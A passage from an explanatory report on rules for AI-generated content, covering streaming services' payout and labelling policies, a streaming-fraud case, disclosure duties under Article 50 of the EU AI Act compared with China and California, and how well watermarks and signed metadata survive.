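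Perkins is British, and the Act protects users in the EU. If he had lived in Dublin, YouTube's refusal to identify any videos would have been hard to reconcile with that duty. YouTube's reviewers look at particular videos to judge a channel, so they could list those videos and describe what they have in common, even though YouTube could argue that it judges the channel as a whole and no particular video is at fault. The creator would then know what to dispute or change, but spammers would also learn which features had led to their detection.

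EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, but its decisions do not bind the platform. The owner of Chase Car, a channel about electric cars, tried this. He says an automated system stopped his payments in 2024 for reused content, and a human reviewer then cleared him. In November 2024 YouTube terminated the channel for spam. Gamepressure's *YouTuber loses channel to AI error, wins legal battle* reports that the dispute body ADROIT decided in his favour in July 2025 because YouTube could not point to a violation. YouTube had not acted on the ruling at the time of his latest update, according to Search Engine Journal.

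Another certified body, Appeals Centre Europe, received 343 eligible disputes about YouTube between November 2024 and August 2025 but decided only 29 of them. According to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, the centre said this was because YouTube had not sent it any of the disputed content. An outside reviewer cannot judge whether videos are repetitive without seeing them.

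## Rules that turn on whether a machine made the work

Under YouTube's repetition rule, a channel can lose its income regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote the scripts. On 4 December 2026, the company announced a rule for music that depends only on whether a machine made the song. Someone who generates a single excellent song loses money under this rule, while a band that records 300 nearly identical songs is unaffected.

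### YouTube's subscription money

YouTube pays for music from advertising and from subscriptions to YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. It is now excluding fully AI-generated tracks from the subscription payouts. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's recorded-music business, argues in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that this money "should benefit the people who make the music".

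Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) points out that fully AI-generated tracks can stay on YouTube and earn advertising money if they meet its general payment rules. Music that is only partly AI-made still qualifies for both kinds of income. YouTube also launched a tool that finds AI imitations of a participating singer's voice so the singer can ask for their removal. The tool is separate from the payment rule because a real band may play on a song with a cloned voice.

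Diab told the Financial Times that a "huge influx" of low-effort music was taking money from human artists. But Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* that he also said the financial impact on artists had not been significant so far. Music executives had lobbied for the change for months, and Hutchinson notes that YouTube needs a good relationship with the industry to remain important for promoting music. For now, the rule may improve that relationship more than it raises musicians' incomes.

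### Bans, labels and lost recommendations

Tidal, a smaller streaming service, goes further. From 9 December 2026, it will reject new fully AI-generated tracks, delete the ones it has, and forbid distributors (the companies that deliver recordings to streaming services) from sending more. It will keep AI-assisted tracks. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) reports that Tidal expects to delete about 27 million tracks, while *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (Bonifacic, 2026) gives the figure as 29 million.

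*Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that Tidal classed 43 percent of the tracks it received over 90 days as fully AI-generated, and more than 60 percent on 6 November. Tidal also complains of uploaders who impersonate real artists, and has taken down over 65,000 tracks for suspected impersonation. That is only about one for every 400 tracks it now plans to delete, so impersonation can't be the main reason for the ban.

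Uploaders kept sending these tracks to Tidal even after it excluded the tracks from royalties. This is weak evidence that withholding payment fails, because an uploader can send the same track to many services and may hardly notice what one of them pays. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025, so its exclusion of these tracks might discourage more uploaders, although they can still earn advertising money there.

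Deezer, a French music service, labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, but still pays royalties for genuine plays. In July 2026 it began deleting such tracks if somebody had promoted them with fake plays or nobody had listened to them for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Wendel (2026) describes in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* a setting that Deezer will add before the end of the year to remove AI music from a listener's search results.

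Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that Spotify labels AI-generated artists and restricts recommendations. Spotify also pays no royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams, a rule it presents as a defence against AI-generated tracks. Spotify can apply this threshold without determining whether a machine made a track, but the rule also denies royalties to human beginners with small audiences.

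Snapchat excludes fully AI-generated videos from Spotlight, but this rule too affects only recommendations. Videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools still qualify, according to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026). If Snapchat treats videos made with competitors' tools more harshly, the rule will also help Snapchat sell its own tools.

### How fake plays drain a shared pool

When a service divides a royalty pool in proportion to plays, undetected fake plays reduce every honest artist's income by the same fraction, *F* / (*S* + *F*), where *S* is the number of genuine plays and *F* is the number of fake ones. Uploading more tracks lets a cheat spread the fake plays thinly enough to look normal, but the extra tracks do not themselves raise that fraction.

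Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time to play them, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023. Spread evenly over 300,000 songs, that would be about 270 plays per song. All those streams on one song would have made it look like a worldwide hit.

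Smith collected $8,091,843.64 from Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) describes how a distributor flagged his streams in March 2018 and threatened that October to withdraw his releases, but he went on collecting royalties for years.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Smith must also return about $8 million (Stereogum, *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case*, 2026).

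Smith committed fraud by using bots to pose as listeners, and he needed AI only to get enough songs for them to play. If he had recorded every song himself and used the same bots, he would have taken the same money from other artists.

Rules that ignore whether a machine made the music could also have limited his income. Under a threshold of 1,000 streams per track, 80.9 million plays could have earned royalties on at most 80,900 tracks, so he would have had to concentrate his plays on fewer tracks and risk attracting attention. If a service divided each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber plays, a bot account could never earn more than its own subscription fee.

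### What an origin rule adds to fraud detection

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. They first passed half in the summer of 2026, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). But these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

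If a streaming service has a $100 million royalty pool, AI tracks get 3 percent of plays, and 85 percent of those plays are fake, the fake plays would claim $2.55 million and the genuine ones $450,000. At 1 percent of plays, the amounts would be $850,000 and $150,000. Refusing to pay for fake plays, as Deezer does, would protect most of this money without requiring the service to determine whether AI made the music. Excluding AI tracks as well would raise everyone else's payments by 0.15 to 0.45 percent.

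These estimates are rough. The 85 percent figure is a maximum, so genuine plays may make up a larger share, and Deezer's decision not to recommend AI tracks presumably reduces genuine listening. An origin rule would also stop payment for the fake plays of AI tracks that fraud detection misses.

There is other evidence that many people do listen to AI music. Of the roughly 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos, 74 percent of streaming users thought their own playlists had none (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). One track in a playlist is not much listening, but it suggests that not all the plays come from bots.

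### The cost of a small error rate

An origin rule for music works only as well as its detector. Suppose a service receives 100,000 tracks a day and people made 60,000 of them, which is close to Tidal's recent average. If the detector wrongly classes 0.1 percent of those 60,000 as fully AI-generated (its false-positive rate), the service excludes 60 human-made works a day, or about 22,000 a year. At a rate of 1 percent, it excludes 600 a day, or 219,000 a year.

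The service might not notice much wrong. If the same detector caught 99.9 percent of the 40,000 AI tracks, about 98.5 percent of the tracks it flagged would be AI-generated, even at the higher error rate. But a musician's risk grows with each track released. If errors were independent, someone who released a 12-track album would have an 11 percent chance of losing at least one track at the higher rate and a 1.2 percent chance at the lower one. In practice, errors probably cluster, so a musician whose style resembles a generator's output might lose most of an album.

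Checking old music would produce many more false flags. A service that ran the detector over 100 million human recordings would wrongly flag 100,000 of them at an error rate of 0.1%, and a million at 1%.

Deezer says it filters out 99.9 percent of AI-generated music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). That figure does not measure how often the detector flags human work, since a detector that flagged every track would catch 100 percent of AI-generated music. GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026) notes that YouTube's announcement gives no error rate and no timetable for appeals about royalties. No one seems to have independently tested any of these services' false-positive rates, which could be well below 0.1 percent or above 1 percent.

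A first estimate of how often a detector wrongly flags human work should not be hard to get. An outside researcher could run the detector on 10,000 recordings from before 2015, which today's music generators can't have made. Any flag would be a mistake, so an error rate of 0.1 percent would produce about ten flags and a rate of 1 percent about 100. The detector might wrongly flag newer human recordings more often, because many musicians now use AI to clean up or master their work, so the researcher would also need recent recordings from musicians who could document how they made them.

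The same mistake also has different consequences for a musician on different services. She loses recommendations on Deezer, subscription royalties on YouTube, and the track itself on Tidal. An error rate that is tolerable for labeling tracks or filtering search results may be far too high for deleting tracks.

### How little human work is enough?

According to GeekRadar, YouTube tells its music partners to class a track as fully generated if a generator produced the finished recording, even if a person refined it over many prompts. A track is partly generated if an artist records her own singing and instruments over a generated string section. Standard pitch correction on a few notes and automated mastering do not count as generation.

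This test measures which sounds came from the generator, not effort or skill. Someone could spend a month on prompts and still have a fully generated track, while a singer who spends five minutes recording one take over a generated backing has a partly generated one. It is less clear how the test classifies a song when the songwriter writes all the lyrics but has a generator produce all the sound, including the vocals.

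YouTube's examples also don't show how much a person must contribute for a song to count as only partly generated. If an uploader can qualify by adding ten seconds of tambourine to a generated song, a mass producer can paste the same ten seconds into 10,000 tracks with almost no effort, and the rule will mainly catch people who don't know about this workaround.

A requirement for a new human performance on every track would be harder to get round cheaply. If Smith had 300,000 songs, they earned him about $27 each over the scheme. Paying a performer $26 a song, the fee in the listing related to the Virelox video network, would have used up nearly all of that. But YouTube would have to check that each performance was new, and a producer with a few popular songs could easily afford the fee.

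YouTube could instead require a minimum share of each track to be human-made, but it would have to decide how to measure that share. If it counted parts, a singer with a generated orchestra would supply only one of perhaps 40, even though it is the one most people listen to. Measuring by seconds would favour somebody who hummed quietly through the whole track over somebody who played a brilliant 20-second solo.

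A producer can also hire a band to perform a song that an AI system composed. As with the Virelox actors, the recording would then contain no AI-generated audio for a detector to find.

Some of the evidence comes from uploaders. Labels and distributors can declare AI use when they deliver a track, and YouTube can add its own findings or classify a track if they leave the field blank. Uploaders now lose subscription royalties if they declare a track fully generated, so they have a reason to claim that a person played something. The subject-line label for advertising email had the same weakness. A watermark from the generator could expose some false declarations if it survived editing, but it would not show whether a human addition, such as a tambourine part, was enough to keep a track from counting as fully generated.

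### Who should share the money

Michael Nash, Universal Music's chief digital officer, supports exclusion. He argues that fans subscribe because of artists, so artists' earnings should better reflect the value their music creates. Tidal's case is partly about attention, as it wants musicians to know that their work will not be "buried under tracks no one asked for".

Public opinion partly supports distinguishing fully from partly AI-made music. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, and 69 percent thought that fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. While 54 percent found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to make a full track with little human involvement, 45 percent accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Deezer licenses its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits from concern about AI music.

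Diab told Flynn that musicians who use Lyria, Google's music generator, or a similar product for part of their work should not lose revenue or recommendations for it. This protects a guitarist who generates a drum track, but not somebody who generates the whole song because they can't sing or pay a band.

That songwriter could reasonably object that if subscribers chose her song and played it 10,000 times, she should get some of their money. YouTube still lets the song earn advertising money. Supporters of exclusion can reply that many listeners don't realise they are playing AI music, so their plays are not clear evidence that they want to pay for it. This reply is much weaker when the service labels the song as AI-made and people play it anyway.

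## Disclosure duties under Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires people, in some cases, to disclose that an AI system was involved. It does not limit what they may generate or how much of it they may publish. A streaming service takes a similar approach when it labels a song as AI-made but still pays for it, leaving the judgement to the listener.

### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

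*Article 50* divides disclosure duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the party that uses it. Under paragraph 2, the provider of a generative system must put a mark that software can read in the system's output, whether that is text, pictures, sound or video, so that others can detect that AI made or manipulated it. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as feasible, and the provider may take cost into account.

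Under paragraph 4, the deployer must disclose the origin of deepfakes. The same paragraph covers AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Paragraph 5 requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people no later than their first exposure. (Article 50 also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and it has a separate rule on emotion recognition.)

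The labelling duty is much narrower than the marking duty, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*. A generated cartoon of a teapot needs only a mark, but a realistic video of a minister giving a speech she never gave also needs a label, since viewers can't see the mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, therefore do not let a deployer rely on the provider's mark instead of adding a label. A notice in the terms of use or under several layers of menus doesn't count as a label either, because people can easily miss it.

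Most of Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking outputs, but it gave deployers no extra time. Deployers do not have to label deepfakes they generated before 2 August, but they must label older AI text if they publish it after that date. This gives them a reason to claim falsely that an undated deepfake was generated before 2 August.

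### What counts as a deepfake

The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, but not text. The content must be made or altered by an AI system, resemble "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events, and falsely appear to a person to be authentic or true.

The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the word covers an invented but realistic doctor but not a dragon. This makes sense in a rule against deception, because an invented doctor can mislead patients as easily as a copy of a real one. However, this reading stretches the word, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the meaning, and a company facing a fine over an invented influencer could reasonably argue that she does not resemble any existing person.

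Content can be a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive. The deployer has to consider the people likely to see it, including children and elderly people, rather than an average viewer. Whether content is a deepfake also depends on context. Cinema audiences expect artificial scenery, so a generated prairie behind real actors is not a deepfake, but a digital replica of a dead actor usually is. In advertising, a picture counts as a deepfake if it makes a product look better than it is, but a real car in front of generated mountains generally doesn't count.

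Accounts differ on whether the final guidelines are wider or narrower than the May draft. The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* describes a wider definition that now covers digital replicas and plausible subjects. Startmag's *Here's how the EU watered down the rules on labels for deepfakes* reports that the Commission narrowed the labelling system after pressure from the advertising industry. Both can be right, because the final version covers more kinds of subject but also gives deployers more room to argue that their audience would not think the content was real.

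### Two layers of marking and an icon

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Six independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers, civil society groups and governments. It has one section for providers and one for deployers, which organisations can sign separately.

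The guidelines let a provider use a single marking technique if it is good enough. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), signatories to the Code must apply at least two layers to content that will circulate online: digitally signed metadata attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that only C2PA, an open standard for signed records of a file's origin, meets the Code's criteria for metadata.

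Plain text in a chat window or on a web page can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark for it. Text of fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs no mark. That is about 150 English words, longer than many social media posts. A propagandist could therefore use a system that complies with the Code to generate thousands of short, unmarked comments.

Providers must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. For plain text, they may for now restrict the tool to verified users, such as researchers, journalists and authorities, because text watermarks are less reliable. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work together.

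The Code supplies an EU icon in three versions. "AI GENERATED" is for content with no human-made elements or editorial control apart from prompting, "AI MODIFIED" is for human work that AI has partly altered, and a plain "AI" can cover either. In user tests, people found the versions with a word beside "AI" clearer than the plain one. Deployers may use an equivalent label instead of the icon. In a video, the label must appear at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals. An audio deepfake needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start.

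About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission's list, updated on 18 November, has 266. The section for providers has 103 signatories and the section for deployers has 219, so 56 organisations signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, the image generator Midjourney or ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show by other means that they do, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's.

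The deployers on the list include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, about a dozen advertising agencies, several Greek news sites and the European Court of Auditors. Even without the Code, few of them seem likely to have passed off deepfakes as real. The American "ADV:" label for email had the same limitation.

### How producers could use the exemptions

The exemption for reviewed text has two conditions. Someone with relevant knowledge must check the substance of the text, including the facts, and a person or company must hold legal responsibility for publishing it. A spell-check or a review by a second AI system is not enough. If the publisher uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies.

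A website owner could name himself as editor, approve every article unread and leave off the label. Under the guidelines, contact details should be public, but they can be those of a company or a job title, so a shell company with an email address may formally be enough. An authority would have to find out how the articles were reviewed. Records from the publishing software could help by showing, for example, that one person approved 300 articles in an hour, which is too many to have checked the facts in them.

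The exemption for artistic, creative, satirical and fictional work is less useful to someone who wants to hide the origin of a deepfake. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as a notice beside a picture in a gallery. The work must also be evidently artistic or satirical to the people who see it, so a campaign that publishes a plausible fake confession could not rely on the word "parody" in its account description. If a clip is both informative and creative, the ordinary rule applies.

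A satirist's clip may still mislead people if somebody removes the notice and reposts the clip. Neither person would have a duty under Article 50 to restore the notice, because the satirist does not have to plan for strangers who spread the clip beyond its foreseeable audience, and the person who reposts it has not used an AI system.

Ordinary editing needs no mark if it leaves the meaning, style and intent intact. The European Commission lists grammar correction, noise reduction, minor colour changes, the blurring of faces and the translation of text as edits that need no mark. Summaries, face swaps and cloned speech do need marks. The test is the effect of the edit, regardless of its size or how the producer describes it. Even a one-word edit can reverse the meaning, such as deleting "not" from a politician's statement.

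The same edit can also be trivial in one picture and serious in another. Removing a passer-by from a hotel advertisement rarely misleads anyone, whereas removing a police officer from a news photograph might. The provider of the editing software can't easily tell these cases apart because it doesn't know what the picture is for. Marking every altered image would be the safe choice, but it would also label many harmless holiday photos as manipulated by AI.

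The widest gap is private use. The Act does not apply to deployers who act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which the guidelines illustrate with examples that include individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. The May draft was stricter, and Garina (2026) reported in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that it might have required an individual to label a public deepfake about a matter of public interest. Under the final version, an unpaid supporter of a political party can clone an opponent's voice and post the unlabelled result to a million people.

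Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional, as does anyone acting on a professional's behalf. A party therefore can't avoid the duty by asking volunteers to post its deepfakes, though an authority would have to find out who had asked them. The provider of the voice generator must mark the audio in every case.

Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce certain risks to society, and lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video as one way to do so. A platform that offers its own image generator is a provider and must mark the output.

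A rule for platforms would reach far more viewers, because a few companies run the services where most people see deepfakes. But those companies would have to judge the origin of content they did not make, and would risk the same errors that music services already do. The EU instead puts the duty on the person who knows the content's origin, which works badly if that person is anonymous or wants to deceive.

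Producers can also avoid the duty by changing the medium. The guidelines define text as characters that people can read, so an AI-written script that a human actor speaks on camera is probably not published text. The footage is not a deepfake either. If so, the Virelox network's videos would not have needed a label in the EU, even though a language model seems to have written much of what viewers heard.

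### Five cases

In each of these cases, the deployer is acting professionally and expects an audience in the EU. It makes no difference if the deployer is based elsewhere.

For example, a marketing firm might use AI to generate a recording in which a party leader appears to admit taking bribes. The recording is a deepfake because the voice resembles an existing person and listeners would take it for real. The provider of the AI system must mark the recording, and the firm must disclose that it is AI-generated when listeners first hear it. If the firm makes an obviously absurd sketch in the same voice, it must still disclose that the sketch is AI-generated, but can do so less obtrusively. Labelling the first recording does not make it lawful, because other laws, such as defamation law, still apply.

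The Commission gives a video of mice arguing about cheese as an example of content that is not a deepfake. The producer therefore doesn't have to label such videos, however many it makes, although the AI system's provider must mark each one. A realistic animal that doesn't talk is harder to classify. If Bandar Apna Dost's monkey took a banana from a market stall, the scene could plausibly have happened, and young children might well believe it. That video could need a label, even though a video of the same monkey talking would not.

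Suppose a news site publishes 300 AI-generated reports a day, without review, on subjects such as council decisions and hospital waiting times. The reports inform the public on matters of public interest, so the site's owner must put a notice at or near the top of each one. The guidelines include a very similar example, a website that posts AI-generated articles about EU policy without review. Generated fiction on the news site would need no label, because its purpose is not to inform the public. A realistic generated photograph of a council meeting would need its own label as a deepfake.

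If the owner of the same site hires people who check the facts and can reject a report, and publishes the contact details of the company responsible, the reports no longer need a label, even if a language model wrote every word. The generated photograph still does, because the exemption for editorial review covers only text. If each report takes ten minutes to check, 300 reports take 50 hours of work a day, which costs €1,250 at €25 an hour. A token review of ten seconds per report would take 50 minutes and save the owner more than €1,200 a day.

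Suppose a university uses AI to translate a professor's lecture from English into Spanish and speak it in a copy of her voice. A translation of the text alone would not need a mark, but the cloned speech does. The university should probably also label the video, because listeners could easily believe that the professor had recorded it in Spanish. Adding Spanish subtitles instead would not create a deepfake. If the professor had lost her voice and used a synthetic copy to speak her own words, the speech would not need a mark, because the Commission exempts this kind of assistive technology.

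A publisher may have to label a machine-translated article even though the provider of the translation software need not mark it. The guidelines give a human-reviewed translation as an example of text exempt from the publisher's labelling duty, which implies that an unreviewed translation of an article on public policy may need a label. A newspaper could therefore have to label automatic translations of its own human-written reports.

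The number of items does not affect the answer in any of these cases. Even a single recording of the party leader must be labelled, and the rule does not limit the number of labelled recordings. The closest the guidelines come to a count is in treating text as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. A message to a small private group therefore falls outside the duty.

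### Fines and the first months of enforcement

Violations of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

This protects small companies from ruinous fines, but it also limits the fine for a small producer who breaks the law deliberately. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. If Adavia Davis counted as a small business, his maximum fine would be roughly $14,000 to $22,000, based on the revenue he reported for his faceless YouTube channels. An authority might impose more than one fine for separate violations, but a producer who expects to be caught rarely could treat a single fine as a business expense.

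National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules, do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and the complainant need not have suffered any harm. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that its AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large platforms or search engines.

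The burden of proof is divided between companies and the authorities. Companies that have not signed the Code have to explain how they comply, and may receive more requests for information than signatories. Signatories can expect the authorities to focus on whether they have kept their commitments, and keeping them may reduce a fine. But an authority that accuses a deployer of hiding AI use still has to show that an AI system was involved, which is hard if the provider's mark has disappeared.

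The visible steps so far have been mostly administrative. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have approved the Code. The Commission also planned two task forces of signatories for September 2026 to share methods and develop the icons. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 yet, but this is weak evidence of how strict the authorities will be, since the marking duty has covered older systems only since 2 December.

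The costs are also uncertain. The European Commission maintains that the Code adds no burden beyond the Act. A large provider mainly has to build watermarks and a detection tool, and can spread the cost over billions of outputs. A small provider may rely on marks from the company whose model it uses, or buy them from a specialist, but remains responsible if they do not work. A deployer can put an icon on a video for almost nothing, but may lose more from viewers who leave when they see it.

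### Objections

Companies had little time to prepare. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* notes that the final guidelines appeared less than two weeks before the duties began, and the Code only six weeks before the guidelines. Existing providers got four extra months for marking, but publishers still had to decide in late July which articles to label.

Vagueness is a more lasting problem. Garina points out that the line between a deepfake and ordinary editing, the scope of artistic work and the right form of disclosure all depend on the case. The final guidelines, published after she wrote, added many examples but kept the case-by-case approach. Less cautious companies can usually find an example that resembles what they want to do, while cautious ones may label almost everything, which would make the label less informative.

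Newspapers could object that the text rule treats a small amount of AI use much like a large one. If a local paper adds a generated summary to a reporter's article about the town council, it must either label the summary or have somebody review it. Readers who see the icon near the headline may think a machine wrote the whole article. The paper can avoid this by placing the notice directly above the summary, or by having the reporter check the summary, which should take a minute or two.

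Civil society groups have asked for stronger rules. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, called for changes on privacy, records of a file's history, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and public reporting in its *Submission COP Second draft* (2026). It warned that companies disagree about which parts of signed metadata count as personal data. A mark that revealed who had made or edited a video could endanger someone filming police violence.

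The final guidelines address part of this concern. They specify that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. They also do not require a full record of a file's history, which protects privacy but gives WITNESS less than it wanted on that point. Open-source systems remain subject to Article 50, but a developer who releases only a model, rather than a complete system, is encouraged but not required to build in marks.

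### China and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and give platforms a much larger role. Providers must add hidden marks to the metadata of generated files, and visible or audible labels to content that might confuse the public. Platforms must check uploaded files for the marks. If a platform finds one, it labels the item as AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares AI use, it labels the item as possibly AI-generated. If there is no mark or declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the item as suspected AI-generated.

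People who publish AI-generated content on these platforms must declare it, whether or not they earn money from it. The unpaid party supporter who may post an unlabelled voice clone in the EU would have to disclose it in China. The talking-animal videos would also get a label if the marks were still in the files. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels. A user can ask a provider for content without a visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

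The Chinese system closes some of the EU's gaps, but it reduces anonymity and harms people when platforms misjudge their work. A platform may label a photographer's picture as suspected AI content because it contains traces that resemble AI generation. The system also keeps a record of who asked for unlabelled content, which is more worrying in a country where the state punishes political satire.

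California's AI Transparency Act is narrower than either. It began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, after the legislature postponed it from January. It covers only images, video and audio, and only providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in their output, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

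California does not require people who use the system to label anything, so neither the marketing firm nor the news site would have a duty under this law. A 2025 amendment will extend the law to large platforms from 1 January 2027. They will have to check uploaded content for standard origin data, show users what they find and leave the data in place. This is closer to China's approach than to the EU's, but California platforms will not have to label content that only looks synthetic.

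## Whether marks survive and labels change what people do

For a disclosure to reach the viewer, the AI system has to mark its output, the mark has to survive editing and uploading, the platform has to find it, and the label has to appear where people look. If each of these four steps worked 80 percent of the time and failures were independent, viewers would see a label on only 41 percent of the AI-generated items in their feeds. Several of the rates researchers have measured are below 80 percent.

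### What signed metadata can prove

C2PA is an open standard for signed metadata. The camera or software that makes a file also writes a manifest, which lists how the file was made and edited and whether AI was involved. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the manifest and hash with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can later recompute the hash, verify the signature and check whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

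A successful check shows that a particular signer made these statements about this file and that both the statements and the file are unchanged, but not that the statements are true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that a scene is real. For example, a camera can sign an accurate record of a staged photograph.

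Even this limited proof can be unreliable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses C2PA's security and advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. In one example, a Nikon camera had signed an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking tool still accepted the signature while another rejected it. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. The standard's developers have since adopted some of the paper's suggestions.

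The more common problem is that the manifest disappears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it out, because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. People can therefore remove it without meaning to.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the content itself. For images, an encoder makes small changes that people can't see, and a matching decoder looks for them. Google adds its watermark this way after the system has generated the picture, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025).

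The evidence from a watermark is statistical. In a method for text that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two groups before each word, and the generator favours words from one of them. If the groups are equally large, unmarked text uses the favoured group about half the time. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would by chance draw 130 or more of 200 words from that group, but roughly one in 60 would draw 33 or more of 50, which is about the same share. Short texts are therefore hard to mark reliably, which helps explain why the EU's Code of Practice exempts them.

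A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, often just an identifier, but it survives ordinary handling better. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated files to four platforms and downloaded them again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could read.

The winners of a watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reported in 2025 that they had removed about 96 percent of the watermarks with negligible loss of image quality. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) cite this result and similar ones for audio, and accept that sophisticated attackers can remove even the best current watermarks. Detection tools have weaknesses too. In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication about digital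 deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled five of them.

Young and colleagues recommend using both techniques, with a watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest. They examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (codes for recognising near-copies of a known file) and found that 20 give high confidence. Most files never had a manifest, so this doesn't mean a third of images can be verified. All 20 combinations also require the file's hash to match the manifest, and a cropped picture's hash will not match, though its watermark may survive. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and so has an interest in the standard's success, but Young and colleagues are fairly frank about the standard's limits.

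### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and 40 percent of those still carry a mark. Of every 100 pictures, 80 have no mark, and 30 of those 80 are AI-generated. A missing mark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50 to about 38 percent, which is too little to justify trusting the picture. Viewers learn even less from a missing mark when the picture comes from someone who wants to deceive people, because that person would have chosen a tool that doesn't add one.

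*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty applied. Only 19 added a machine-readable mark, and nine put a visible label on the picture. Five of those nine let users remove the label, in some cases by paying. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked the output, compared with two of the ten systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some of the Hugging Face models came from developers who use watermarks in their own products.

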